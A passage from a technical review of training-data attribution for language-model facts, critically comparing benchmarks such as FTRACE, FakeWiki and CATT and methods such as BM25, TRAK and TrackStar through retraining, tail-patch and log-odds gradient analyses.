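Rewording is a compromise, since it changes the names and phrasing but keeps texts that state the fact. Li and colleagues do this in FakeWiki by testing methods on transformed queries as well as clean ones. Another option is to have each method rank only sentences that name both entities. Matching names would then no longer help BM25 much, and a method would need to recognise which sentences state the relation. T-REx couldn't provide the answer key for such a test, because AllEnt would label almost all of those sentences as support.

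## Do the labelled sentences change what the model says?

A labelled sentence states the queried fact, but the model may have learned the fact from somewhere else. To find out, researchers have to change the training data and see whether the model's answers change. They can delete the sentence and retrain the model, or train the finished model on the sentence again and measure how much more likely the answer becomes.

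### Removing the texts and retraining

TRAK had found far fewer labelled supports in FTRACE than BM25, and Park and colleagues wanted to know whether the fault lay with TRAK or with the answer key. They chose 50 facts that mT5-small could recall only after fine-tuning, then made three reduced copies of the training data. For two of the copies, they deleted the 500 texts that TRAK or BM25 ranked highest for each fact. For the other, they deleted every labelled support. They fine-tuned the pretrained model again on each copy and averaged the results over eight models:

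| Deleted texts | Number of texts | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled supports | 10,780 | 12% |

TracIn took part only in their ranking test, so it has no figure here.

According to the labels, the third copy contains no sentence that states any of the 50 facts, yet the models trained on it still answered 88% of the questions correctly. Deleting TRAK's choices lowered accuracy almost three times as much as deleting the labelled supports. TRAK's list was about two-thirds longer than the list of labelled supports, but deleting BM25's list, which was as long as TRAK's, had a much smaller effect.

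Park and colleagues suggest three explanations. The labels may contain errors, although they doubt that errors alone could produce such a large difference. The model may combine facts, as in their example of the pyramid at Giza. It may also learn a pattern from sentences about other subjects. For example, a model trained on "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" could infer that a person from Korea is Korean. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low MRR reflects a problem with the benchmark. They distinguish "fact tracing", which looks for texts that support a statement, from "behavior tracing", which looks for the texts that caused the model to output it.

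The case for TRAK is weaker than it looks in the table. Park and colleagues measured each drop from 100%, because they had selected facts that the original model answered correctly. Yu and colleagues found that a model retrained on the full data with a new seed misses about one in seven such facts, so some or all of the 10% and 12% drops could come from retraining. Yu and colleagues then repeated the test with a proper control and equal numbers of deleted texts. Deleting the labelled supports again made little difference, but so did deleting the texts chosen by a single-model version of TRAK.

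### Why might deleting the labelled supports do so little?

One possible reason is that a model can learn a fact from whichever supporting sentences remain. Park and colleagues try to avoid this by deleting all the labelled supports together, but the model can still learn the fact from any supporting sentences that the labelling missed.

Suppose 40 sentences state a fact, and each has an independent 10% chance of teaching it to the model. The model then has a 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, probability of learning the fact. If the answer key lists only 20 of the 40 sentences, deleting those 20 lowers that probability by only 11 percentage points, to 88%, even though every labelled sentence is a real cause.

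Missed support probably isn't the whole explanation. BM25's top 500 texts should include many unlabelled sentences that use the standard names, and deleting those texts had no more effect than deleting the labelled supports. The remaining evidence would have to be in paraphrases, in facts spread over several sentences, or in labelled supports that BM25 missed.

Deleting texts can also worsen the model's answers about facts that aren't being tested. If TRAK selects sentences that teach the general link between countries and nationalities, removing them could hurt the model's answers about every nationality. To detect this, researchers need to test the retrained model on other facts.

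### Evidence from pretraining

Nadkarni and colleagues included such a check when they retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They picked facts that a model first answered correctly at the end of a stretch of pretraining and kept answering correctly afterwards. They then repeated that stretch five times, replacing every document that named both the fact's subject and object with an unrelated one.

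The models' accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. If the models had learned the facts only from the replaced documents, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. Replacing every document that named *either* entity suppressed learning completely, but this changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

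The opposite experiment gives better evidence that documents naming both entities matter. When Nadkarni and colleagues moved such documents from a later stretch of training into an earlier one, the models learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. Documents from previous stretches may also have contributed, as may chains of facts that link the two entities.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* compares several kinds of removal from the Persian text used to continue training an English model. The test asks the model to choose among five similar answers for each of 500 facts:

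| Sentences removed from the Persian text | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences that name no tested entity | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences that name the subject and the object | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences that name the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

The English model scored 26.0% before it had seen any Persian text. Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered scores by 14.2 percentage points. The sentences that also name the object account for 6.6 of those points, so they supply less than half of the model's knowledge, but far more than their small share of the text would suggest. According to the study, the rest probably comes from the model connecting entities that appear in different sentences of the same document.

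A similar result holds for word-for-word repetition. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could still complete some passages exactly after being retrained without any text that shared a phrase of a given length with those passages. Some of the passages remained in the training data as shorter fragments, and others were easy to predict.

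### The tail-patch test

One full training run for the models of Chang and colleagues takes 187,000 steps with 1,024 sequences each, so they used a cheaper test than retraining. Their test, which they call a tail-patch, starts from the finished model and takes a single further training step on one text. The score is the change in the probability of the answer:

change(z, q) = p(y | x; θ_z) − p(y | x; θ)

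Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, θ is the finished model's parameters, and θ_z is its parameters after one training step on text z. Chang and colleagues average this change over the top ten texts for each query, then over all 5,415 queries. Testing one method takes about 54,000 steps, but each uses only one text.

The scores appear to be in percentage points of probability:

| Texts | T-REx sentences | C4 passages |
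|---|---|---|
| Labelled supports | +0.52 | not given |
| BM25 | +0.41 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | +0.90 | +2.11 |

TrackStar retrieves fewer supporting texts than BM25, but training on the texts it retrieves raises the answer's probability more than twice as much. On T-REx, these texts also have a larger effect than the labelled supports. The same is true with both alternative sets of prompts.

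Chang and colleagues don't explain how they average over ten labelled supports when a typical fact has fewer. Their results for a single text per fact largely avoid this problem, and the gap remains, with +1.90 for TrackStar's first choice and +0.89 for a labelled support.

*LoRIF* (2026) also found that relevance and influence can differ. A language model judged texts retrieved by comparing the model's activations to be more relevant than those retrieved by LoGRA, a gradient-based method, but the activation-based texts had much lower tail-patch scores.

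### The gap is smaller for facts the model doesn't know

Chang and colleagues also report separate T-REx results for facts that the model answers correctly and incorrectly:

| Texts | Facts answered correctly | Facts answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled supports | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

The examples TrackStar retrieves have more than twice the effect of the labelled sentences for facts the model already gets right, but only about 30% more effect for other facts.

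Saturation can explain much of this. For a one-token answer, the change in probability after a small step is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability before the step. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The gradient from the labelled sentence is also likely to be small if the model can already predict the words that state the fact.

The tail-patch test may therefore give the lowest scores to the sentences that did most to teach the model a fact, because the model already assigns the answer a high probability and more training on those sentences can raise it only slightly.

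### Adding a text to a finished model

A tail-patch measures what the model would learn from a text now, which can differ from what it learned from that text during training. The T-REx results are an extreme case, because Chang and colleagues trained their models on C4. C4 may contain some T-REx sentences, but the test doesn't require the model to have seen any of them. As *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, the texts that mattered most in earlier training may not be the best choice for further training.

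In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between retraining, which measures how much a text contributed to the model, and further training, which measures how sensitive the finished model is to the text. They show mathematically that several gradient-based methods approximate the effect of further training.

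This gives gradient-based methods an advantage in the tail-patch test. To a first approximation, a step of size η on text z changes the answer's probability by:

η p ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

Unlike BM25 and the labels, the plain dot product of the gradients estimates the tail-patch score, because η and p are the same for every text for a given query.

However, resembling the test doesn't guarantee a good score. The dot product of compressed gradients scored only +0.35 on T-REx, less than BM25, and TRAK scored −0.02. Chang and colleagues were surprised that dividing by the gradients' lengths helped, since the test doesn't penalise texts that change the model in many other ways. They think the division reduces noise. TrackStar's result is therefore an achievement, though the test suits its design.

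A higher probability also doesn't show that the model has learned the fact. At least part of the answer's name appears in 62% of TrackStar's top passages from C4. Training on a page that repeats "English" may make the model more likely to give that answer to any question about a language. Researchers could check for this by measuring whether the same answer also becomes more probable for other subjects.

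TrackStar doesn't outperform BM25 in every setting. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) ran a variant of the test on a small model trained on Wikipedia introductions. They took one step on the top ten texts together and measured the relative change in the probability of a sentence the model had written, counting increases and decreases alike. The average change was 57.0% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random texts.

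Berdoz and colleagues used a version of TrackStar without the correction based on test queries, and they used only 25 sentences. Generated sentences may also share long phrases with the training texts, which would help BM25. Their test broadly agreed with full retraining, but they compared the two on only four generated texts from a model trained on literature.

### Do larger models rely more on texts that state the fact?

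Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. TrackStar's MRR rises with model size and training, meaning that its top-ranked texts overlap more with the labelled supports. The researchers infer that more capable models rely more on texts that state a fact and less on loose associations.

This is plausible, since a model that has learned little about a person has to guess from the name. But MRR measures how well TrackStar's ranking matches the labels, and TrackStar may also estimate influence more accurately in better models. A more direct test would compare the effect of removing the labelled supports, or compare their tail-patch scores, across model sizes. Even in the 8-billion-parameter model, the text TrackStar retrieved had a larger effect than the labelled supports, and it is unknown whether the gap closes in today's much larger models.

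### Labelled support as ground truth

A label is better evidence that a text influences the model than a missing label is that a text doesn't. Labelled supporting texts raise the answer's probability on average, and adding documents that name both entities helps a model learn a fact. But unlabelled texts can also influence the answer, so a benchmark for influence can't simply count retrieving one as a mistake.

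Two of TrackStar's top passages from C4 get the same penalty because neither states the queried fact. The passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says he was born in Amsterdam, which is good evidence for the answer "Dutch". The passage for the city where Cadillac was formed describes a podcast about games and comics.

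## How is ground truth built from invented facts?

When a benchmark uses real facts, researchers can't rule out that the model learned an answer from a text the answer key doesn't list. They can largely avoid this problem by making the facts up. If nobody had stated a fact before they wrote it down, they know every text the model could have learned it from.

If a model can't answer a question about an invented fact before training but can after training on a set of added texts, D, it must have learned the answer from something in D. FTRACE's filter for newly learned facts uses the same comparison, but its facts are real, so the model may partly know them before training.

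The comparison only shows that D as a whole made the difference. An answer key makes a narrower claim, that the source is S, the part of D that states the fact. For this to be true, a model trained on D without S would have to fail the question. That is likely if four conditions hold:

1. The fact is new, so the model can't have met it in earlier training.
2. The model can't guess the answer or work it out from other texts.
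3. Tests show that the model learned the fact.
4. The researchers know every text in D that states it.

### Why a rise in accuracy is not enough

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested something close to training on D without S, although their dataset is for studying how models memorise facts, not for fact tracing. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events, write 15 documents about each event in styles such as news stories and blog posts, and then write five questions about each document.

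To check that the facts were new, Kirchenbauer and colleagues also had GPT-4o try to answer each question without seeing the document. They dropped the questions it got right, along with exact duplicates, which left 3,036 of the original 7,500.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the documents about two-thirds of the events, mixed with ordinary web text, and tested it on multiple-choice questions with four options:

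| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about. Training on web text alone brought no such improvement, so the fictional documents caused it, but mostly not by stating the answers.

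Part of the gain came from poor answer options. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often chose it at first. Learning to avoid it accounts for 26% of the newly correct answers about events in the training documents and 30% of those about the other events.

The invented facts may also be too similar to each other. In a question about the entrepreneur behind a fleet of ice cream carts, the correct answer is Lila Sorvino, and the wrong options, taken from the answers to other questions, include Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suspect that the documents about different events overlap more than they intended.

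A model that has to write the answer itself is less likely to succeed by guessing. Still, benchmark builders could easily leave some invented facts out of training and check whether accuracy on those rises too.

The dataset also shows how an answer key for invented facts can be incomplete. Two questions, written from different documents about the same event, both have the answer "Lake Ypsilon". A key that listed only each question's source document could miss other documents that state the same fact.

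### FTRACE-Synth

FTRACE-Synth, the artificial half of FTRACE, meets most of these conditions by using almost no natural language. Akyürek and colleagues created 5,000 numbered entities, each with four written forms, such as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV" for the fourth. They took 37 relations from T-REx and gave each a second wording, so that "was awarded the" also appears as "given to". They connected entities at random to make 50,000 facts.

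Each training example states two facts and hides one entity from each. Here is an example with a query that it supports:

| | What the model reads | What it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | "entity-MMCLXXIV is the official language of ____, CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of ____" | 3082-entity; entity-MMMCCC |
| Query | "entity-3300 was written in ____" | entity-CMXCVII |

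MMMCCC is 3300 in Roman numerals and CMXCVII is 997, so the second half of the training example means that entity 3300 was written in entity 997. The query is for the same fact but uses different forms of both names and the other wording of the relation. The two texts have no whole words in common.

Akyürek and colleagues produced 3.19 million training examples by pairing facts in different ways and hiding different entities. They made 10,000 queries from 5,000 of the facts, using two written forms of each fact.

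The paper reports an average of 62 labelled supports per query, but its other figures suggest about twice as many. Each of the 3.19 million examples contains two facts, so each of the 50,000 facts should appear about 128 times. TracIn's top ten included an average of 9.95 correct texts, for a recall of 8.02%, which implies about 124 supports per query. The figure of 62 may count only one of the two ways to hide an entity.

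The model, mT5, answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81% afterwards. Any written form of the right entity counted as correct. The attribution methods were tested only on facts the model had learned. Because the facts are random, the model can't infer one from another, whereas it might infer a real person's nationality from their birthplace.

However, random facts can create ambiguous queries. Each entity is the subject of ten facts on average. If Akyürek and colleagues drew the relations independently, about a fifth of the queries would have a second correct answer.

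### Why did BM25 lose its lead?

The table shows the results as percentages, averaged over two samples of 200 queries:

| Method | MRR | Share of top ten that are supports | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any text with the right answer | 36.5 | 30.4 | 2.5 |
| BM25 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 4.2 |
| Embeddings | 99.6 | 97.1 | 7.8 |
| TracIn | 100.0 | 99.5 | 8.0 |

On real facts, BM25 had the highest MRR, 29 points above TracIn with the fine-tuned model, but on the invented facts it scored 12 points below TracIn. Akyürek and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that mT5 can't have learned the invented facts in pretraining, so it can't already be saturated on them when fine-tuning starts, and no pretraining texts share the influence. The second is that the queries share fewer words with the texts that support them.

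Both changed at once, so we can't measure their separate effects. But saturation can't directly explain the improvement from 64% to almost 100% for the embedding method, which doesn't use gradients.

BM25 is also at a disadvantage because it splits text only at spaces, so it treats the four forms of a name as four unrelated words. The model breaks names into smaller pieces, which makes "entity-IV" and "IV-entity" look similar. If the forms are equally common, only one support in 16 writes both names exactly as the query does, or about eight of the 124. This would explain why BM25 usually ranks one support near the top, but only half of its top ten results are supports. If BM25 also split names at hyphens, one support in four would match on both names.

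The test is also fairly easy, because a candidate pool has about 124 supports and at most 300 distractors. At least 29% of the texts are therefore correct, and a random order would put about three correct texts in the top ten.

The scores of TracIn and embeddings are only upper bounds, as they are on real facts, because the full training set has roughly 10,000 times as many distractors as the pool.

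### FakeWiki

FakeWiki uses ordinary-looking prose instead of numbered entities. Li and colleagues built and used it as follows:

1. Three language models wrote encyclopedia articles of up to 500 words about people, places, organisations and other things that don't exist.
2. A program removed near-duplicates. A language model then read each title and judged whether it referred to something real. After this existence filter, 3,537 articles remained.
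3. A language model wrote five short questions about each article, with answers of at most five words.
4. A language model also wrote other versions of each article, described below.
5. Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and the other versions. They held back the questions.
6. They asked each trained model the questions. An attribution method then ranked the texts by how well they supported the model's response.

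The other versions come in three kinds:

| Version | How it differs from the article | Does it count as a source? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same facts in different words | Yes |
| Retro-document | An article on an unrelated topic with the five answers hidden in it | Yes |
| Anti-document | Same topic and similar wording, but with the answers removed or changed | No |

Anti-documents test whether a method can distinguish between a text that contains the answer and one that is only about the right topic. Suppose an article says that the invented Velmar Institute opened in 1923. Its anti-document would still describe the institute but leave out the year or give a different one.

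It is less clear that the retro-documents belong in the answer key. The instructions for writing them require each answer to appear once, perhaps as a synonym or in a footnote, in an article unrelated to the questions. A retro-document about bridges might therefore contain the answer "1923" but not state the fact, because it never mentions the Velmar Institute.

FakeWiki also provides less evidence that the facts are new and that the models learned them. The existence filter checks only titles, so an invented town could still be in a real country that a model can guess. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models answered correctly before or after training, whereas Yu and colleagues report accuracy for the made-up functions and rules in CATT.

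Wrong answers are a problem because the labelled article doesn't state them. The training texts seem to include the anti-documents, so a model could answer "1932" because an anti-document gave that year. The answer key would still mark the anti-document as wrong and the original article as right.

### How much better are the new methods?

Li and colleagues test two methods of their own, SteerFuse and ScoringModel, against eleven ways of comparing texts. SteerFuse combines two scores. One comes from SBERT, a separate embedding network that compares each document with the question and response. The other measures how closely the model's activations on a document match the direction associated with the words of its answer. ScoringModel is a small network trained to match responses with their sources.

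The table gives Recall@10, the percentage of responses with at least one valid source in the top ten. The averages cover all nine models, and the second column also includes four kinds of reworded questions.

| Method | Original questions | Original and reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eleven baselines | 55.7 | 37.3 |
| SteerFuse | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| ScoringModel | 77.2 | 52.2 |

The best baseline is chosen separately for each model and kind of question, which should favour the baselines. But the results for individual models suggest that something went wrong in the comparison. On the original questions, the nine models fall into two groups:

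| Method | Average over five models | Average over the other four |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT alone | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Best baseline | 68.7 | 39.5 |
| SteerFuse | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| ScoringModel | 77.1 | 77.4 |

For the first five models, SteerFuse scores hardly better than SBERT alone. For the other four (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B), it scores about twice as high as SBERT alone. Yet Li and colleagues report that SteerFuse beats the better of its two components by only two points on average, and that SBERT supplies about 96% of the benefit of combining them. The most likely explanation is that they scored the SBERT baseline differently for those four models.

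If so, the new methods' average lead is too large. ScoringModel beats the best baseline by 8 points on the first five models and by 38 on the other four. Li and colleagues find that ScoringModel's gains are greatest for larger models, but this may come from the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B is about as large as the models in the second group, but its results resemble those of the smaller models.

Recall@10 is also too lenient to show whether a method can reject anti-documents. If each article has only one anti-document, a method can rank it first and still have nine places left for the article and its paraphrase. Recall@1 is stricter because it counts only the top result. On the original questions, ScoringModel averages 48.3% for the first five models and SBERT averages 48.4%, so the trained method has no advantage there.

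ScoringModel also learns from the same kind of labels that the benchmark uses for scoring. Li and colleagues train it on responses to questions about 80% of the articles and test it on the rest. During training, it learns that paraphrases and retro-documents count as sources and anti-documents don't. The test articles are new to it, but the same language models wrote them from the same instructions. Someone tracing a real model's answers would not have such labels.

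For the original questions, ScoringModel works best when its input comes from SBERT rather than from the activations of the model under study. It can therefore do well by learning which texts answer a question, without measuring how any text changed the model. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the response.

### Comparing the two designs

| | FTRACE-Synth | FakeWiki |
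|---|---|---|
| Training texts | Two facts about numbered entities | Articles and altered versions of them |
| Reason to think the facts are new | Random facts, 0% accuracy before training | Invented topics, titles checked by a language model |
| Evidence of learning | 81% accuracy after training | None reported |
| Methods tested | TracIn, embeddings, BM25 | Text similarity, SteerFuse, ScoringModel |

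FakeWiki is closer than FTRACE-Synth to the texts people would want to trace. A fact appears in an article among other facts about the same topic, and the model has to answer a question it didn't see in training. In FTRACE-Synth, every training example is a pair of short statements in a fixed format, and the queries follow almost the same format. A method could do well on FTRACE-Synth and still fail to find one relevant sentence in a long document.

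The drawback of FakeWiki's natural style is that rare names can reveal the source. A question about the Velmar Institute would probably name it, and perhaps only the article, its paraphrase and its anti-document contain that name. Searching for the name would then be enough to put a valid source in the top ten. In FTRACE-Synth, each entity is in about 20 facts, so it appears in roughly 2,500 training examples. A method has to find the examples that connect it to the right second entity, often with a name written in a different form.

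Li and colleagues try to reduce this problem by rewording the questions, but they don't test BM25. Their closest baseline, MinHash, finds a source in the top ten less than 1% of the time. MinHash measures what share of the words in two texts appear in both, and that share is tiny when a short question and answer is compared with a full article. BM25 would give a rare name a high weight however long the article is, so MinHash's poor result is little evidence of how well word search would do.

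FTRACE-Synth can test whether a gradient-based method finds the source of a new fact when the wording provides few clues. TracIn passes that test on a small pool. FakeWiki can test whether a method finds a document that supports an answer, but Li and colleagues tested no gradient-based methods, so we don't yet know whether gradients help there. Running TracIn and BM25 on FakeWiki, using only questions that the models learned to answer correctly, would test both on more natural text.

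## What changes when repetition and look-alike texts are varied one at a time?

Fact-tracing benchmarks give conflicting results on whether BM25, a word-search method, outperforms gradient-based methods. BM25 found more labelled supports on FTRACE and in the tests by Chang and colleagues, but most gradient-based methods found more in the swapped setting of *DATE-LM*. The benchmarks differ in their training texts, questions and tasks, and Yu and colleagues argue that we can't tell which of these differences causes the conflicting results.

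The CATT benchmark keeps the training recipe fixed and changes one property of the training texts at a time. Some versions change the number of documents that state each fact, or the number of facts. Others add look-alikes, which copy the wording of the question but are about something else.

### Constant functions and routing rules

One CATT task teaches a model invented functions, each of which always returns the same value. For example, the function f7 returns v7 for every whole-number input. Yu and colleagues added both names to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so pretraining can't have included them.

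Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. Each document is 109 to 170 words long and shows the function applied to four numbers. A program rejected any document that left out the function's name or gave a wrong value.

A query reads "The output of f7(67) is", and the answer is v7. The documents never contain the phrase "the output of" or apply a function to a number from 1 to 100, because these are reserved for the queries. The model therefore has to apply what it learned to a new number and new wording.

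For each document about f7, Yu and colleagues can add a look-alike such as "The output of g7(31) is v7", which has the query's wording and answer but a different function. The answer key counts it as a wrong result. However, it trains the model to write v7 after "The output of", so it may have some real influence on the answer, like the sentence about Grinnell College. Models trained without look-alikes answered every question correctly once each function had at least five documents, so the look-alikes aren't necessary for correct answers. But no removal test checks whether look-alikes affect the models that are trained on them.

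In the other task, the model learns rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch. Each rule covers one category of object and depends on one of four attributes. For example, luggage goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. A document lists eight example cases and states the rule. The query is which queue a torn, heavy, unlocked valise with a red strap should go to. The training texts contain neither the word "valise" nor that combination of attributes. This task has no look-alikes, because each rule has its own attribute words.

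### How the models were trained

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 facts, with between 1 and 50 documents per fact. Larger sets contained all the documents in the smaller ones. They repeated the fine-tuning three times for each combination of fact and document counts, with the documents in a different order each time.

The experiments used LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters to a model (130 million here) and trains those instead of the original ones. The function task also involved training the entries for the new tokens. The gradient-based methods use only the LoRA parameters, so they can't detect anything the model stored in the new tokens' entries.

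Changing the number of documents per fact also changes how well the model memorises each document. Without look-alikes, every model trains for about 1,000 steps, so it trains on each document 200 times if there is one per fact but only four times if there are 50. This keeps exposure to each fact constant but does not fully isolate the effect of repetition.

Most of the models learned their facts. On functions, accuracy was 89% with one document per fact and 100% with five or more. With look-alikes, it ranged from 78% to 99%. On rules, it rose from 69% with three documents to 96% with 50. Models with one document per rule did little better than chance, so Yu and colleagues left them out of the main tests.

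The training also damaged the models' other knowledge. The original model scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but the three fine-tuned models that were tested scored between 20% and 34%. CATT's models are therefore unusual in that they memorised a narrow set of texts and lost much of what they could do before.

### What repetition and look-alikes do to the scores

The table shows Recall@N, the share of a query's N supporting documents that a method ranks in its top N. All results use 50 facts, so a random order would score 0.02, or 0.01 with look-alikes. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the gradients.

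| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 documents each | Functions with look-alikes, 50 each | Rules, 50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRAK, less compressed | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Repetition hurts TRAK most, partly because standard TRAK compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers. Increasing this to about 127,000 numbers raises its recall with 50 documents from 0.07 to 0.51.

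TRAK's formula may also contribute, because it divides credit among similar texts. If N documents and the query all had the same gradient, of length 1, each document would score about 1/N. Each of 50 such documents would score about 0.02, compared with 1 for a single document, and random errors could easily be larger than 0.02. The low score is a reasonable estimate of the effect of deleting one of 50 equivalent documents, but it makes the documents harder to find.

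Park and colleagues designed TRAK to average over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, partly to cope with redundant examples. Yu and colleagues apply TRAK to one model at a time, so their results don't show how well averaging copes with redundancy.

EK-FAC's decline is smaller and less regular. Its recall falls from 0.74 with five documents per fact to 0.37 with 30, then rises to 0.45 with 50. Grad-Dot's recall is near zero at every level of repetition.

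Look-alikes reduce TRAK's recall to almost zero even with one document per fact. TRAK multiplies each text's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. Because the models had nearly memorised the real documents, this weight was below 0.01 for those documents, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the look-alikes. The weight therefore favours look-alikes by a factor of about 20. Without it, TRAK's recall is 0.85 with one document per fact, but still zero with 50.

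TrackStar's result is less informative because Yu and colleagues leave out the method's correction based on the test queries. That correction gives less weight to the query's template, which look-alikes copy exactly, so the full method might do better.

BM25 finds nearly all the supporting documents because it can search for a function's unique name or a rule's attribute words. The gradient-based methods fail even though the texts contain clear links to the query.

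Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than repetition or look-alike texts. This holds for most methods but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per function, its recall was 0.67 for 50 functions and 0.22 for 100.

### How a confident prediction disappears

To find out why gradient-based methods fail, Yu and colleagues split a document's score into one part for each token. For a document z with T tokens, an influence function gives:

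score(z, q) = (1/T) Σ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_t(z)

Here L_t is the loss on token t, and the sum runs over all tokens. The gradient of L_t is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p_t, where p_t is the probability the model gives token t, so saturation affects each token separately.

At p_t = 0.99, this factor is 0.01, which removes 99% of the log-odds gradient. At p_t = 0.10, it is 0.90. If the log-odds gradients of two such tokens match the query equally well, the token the model predicts badly counts 90 times as much as the one it predicts well.

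This is a problem because a trained model can predict "v7" confidently in the documents that taught it about f7. The tokens that state the fact then contribute almost nothing, while an arbitrary number or an unusual word can contribute a lot.

Yu and colleagues' proposed solution is to use the log-odds gradient for every token in the training text. For a one-token answer, the query's factor doesn't affect a dot-product ranking, because it multiplies every document's score by the same amount. All the answers in CATT are single tokens, so the benchmark can't test how well the method handles longer answers, where the model may assign high probability to some tokens and low probability to others.

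Dropping the factor 1 − p weakens the score's theoretical basis. Park and colleagues derived TRAK from logistic regression, a simple statistical model in which this factor is part of the estimate of the effect of deleting an example. Without it, the score no longer estimates the effect of an ordinary training step. The argument for dropping it is that the finished model may be confident about a text because it trained on that text, so a small gradient at the end of training is poor evidence that the model learned little from it. Whether dropping the factor works in practice has to be tested.

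### Averaging over a document

Even with log-odds gradients, averaging over a long document can hide the scores of a few important tokens, so Yu and colleagues also try averaging only the ten highest token scores.

A made-up example shows how the two changes work together. Suppose a real document has 240 tokens. Five of them state the answer, and each has a log-odds score of 10 and a probability of 0.99. The rest score zero. A look-alike has 12 tokens, each with a log-odds score of 1 and a probability of 0.8.

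| Gradients | Tokens averaged | Real document | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | Top ten | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds | All | 0.21 | 1 |
| Log-odds | Top ten | 5 | 1 |

The real document ranks above the look-alike only with both changes. Grad-Dot's recall followed a similar pattern for one model trained with look-alikes and 50 documents per function:

| Gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
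|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Each change alone helps more in this model than it usually does. Averaged over different numbers of documents per function, recall with look-alikes was 0.14 with only the top ten tokens, 0.05 with only log-odds, and 0.99 with both.

Without look-alikes, log-odds gradients alone raised Grad-Dot's average recall from 0.07 to 0.99, so choosing the top tokens could add almost nothing. With look-alikes, averaging does so much harm largely because they are only about 12 tokens long. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85. The dilution that Yu and colleagues describe is therefore partly a bias towards short texts. Testing look-alikes as long as the real documents would show how much of the problem remains.

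The two changes together raised the average recall of six methods by between 35 points (TrackStar) and 72 points (Grad-Dot). With look-alikes, using the top ten tokens alone raised EK-FAC's recall from 0.06 to 0.87, while TrackStar reached only 0.13 with both changes. TrackStar divides by the length of the whole document's gradient, which may favour short texts, but Yu and colleagues have not confirmed that this explains its low recall.

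Rules remained difficult. EK-FAC did best with both changes, at 0.55, and no other gradient-based method exceeded 0.35. In one document, the highest-scoring tokens changed from object names to queue names, and the document rose from rank 1,499 of 1,500 to rank 12. But all the rules share the same two queues, so "Birch" is a much weaker clue to the right document than "v7".

The best number of tokens to average also depends on the task. Ten works well for functions, while rules need more. Researchers can use CATT's answer key to find a good number for it, but someone tracing a real model's answer has no such key.

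### Why did log-odds make no difference to TrackStar?

Using log-odds gradients hardly changed the MRR for Chang and colleagues. However, they multiplied each token's log-odds gradient by its confidence factor, which Yu and colleagues leave out. This multiplication converts the log-odds gradient back into the ordinary gradient, so their test compares two ways of calculating nearly the same score.

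TRAK's MRR fell sharply when Chang and colleagues applied a single correction to each text, and this result is harder to reconcile with CATT. The correction ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0 and had little effect on the ranking, so this version of TRAK was close to using log-odds gradients with no correction.

The difference may depend on which tokens the model predicts confidently. CATT's models had memorised their documents, including the answers. The models Chang and colleagues tested had not memorised the T-REx sentences, so their most confident predictions were probably common words and the ends of longer words. Log-odds gradients would then amplify tokens that have little to do with the fact. If so, using them should help most with texts the model has learned well, and could make results worse on other texts.

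### Retraining on real facts

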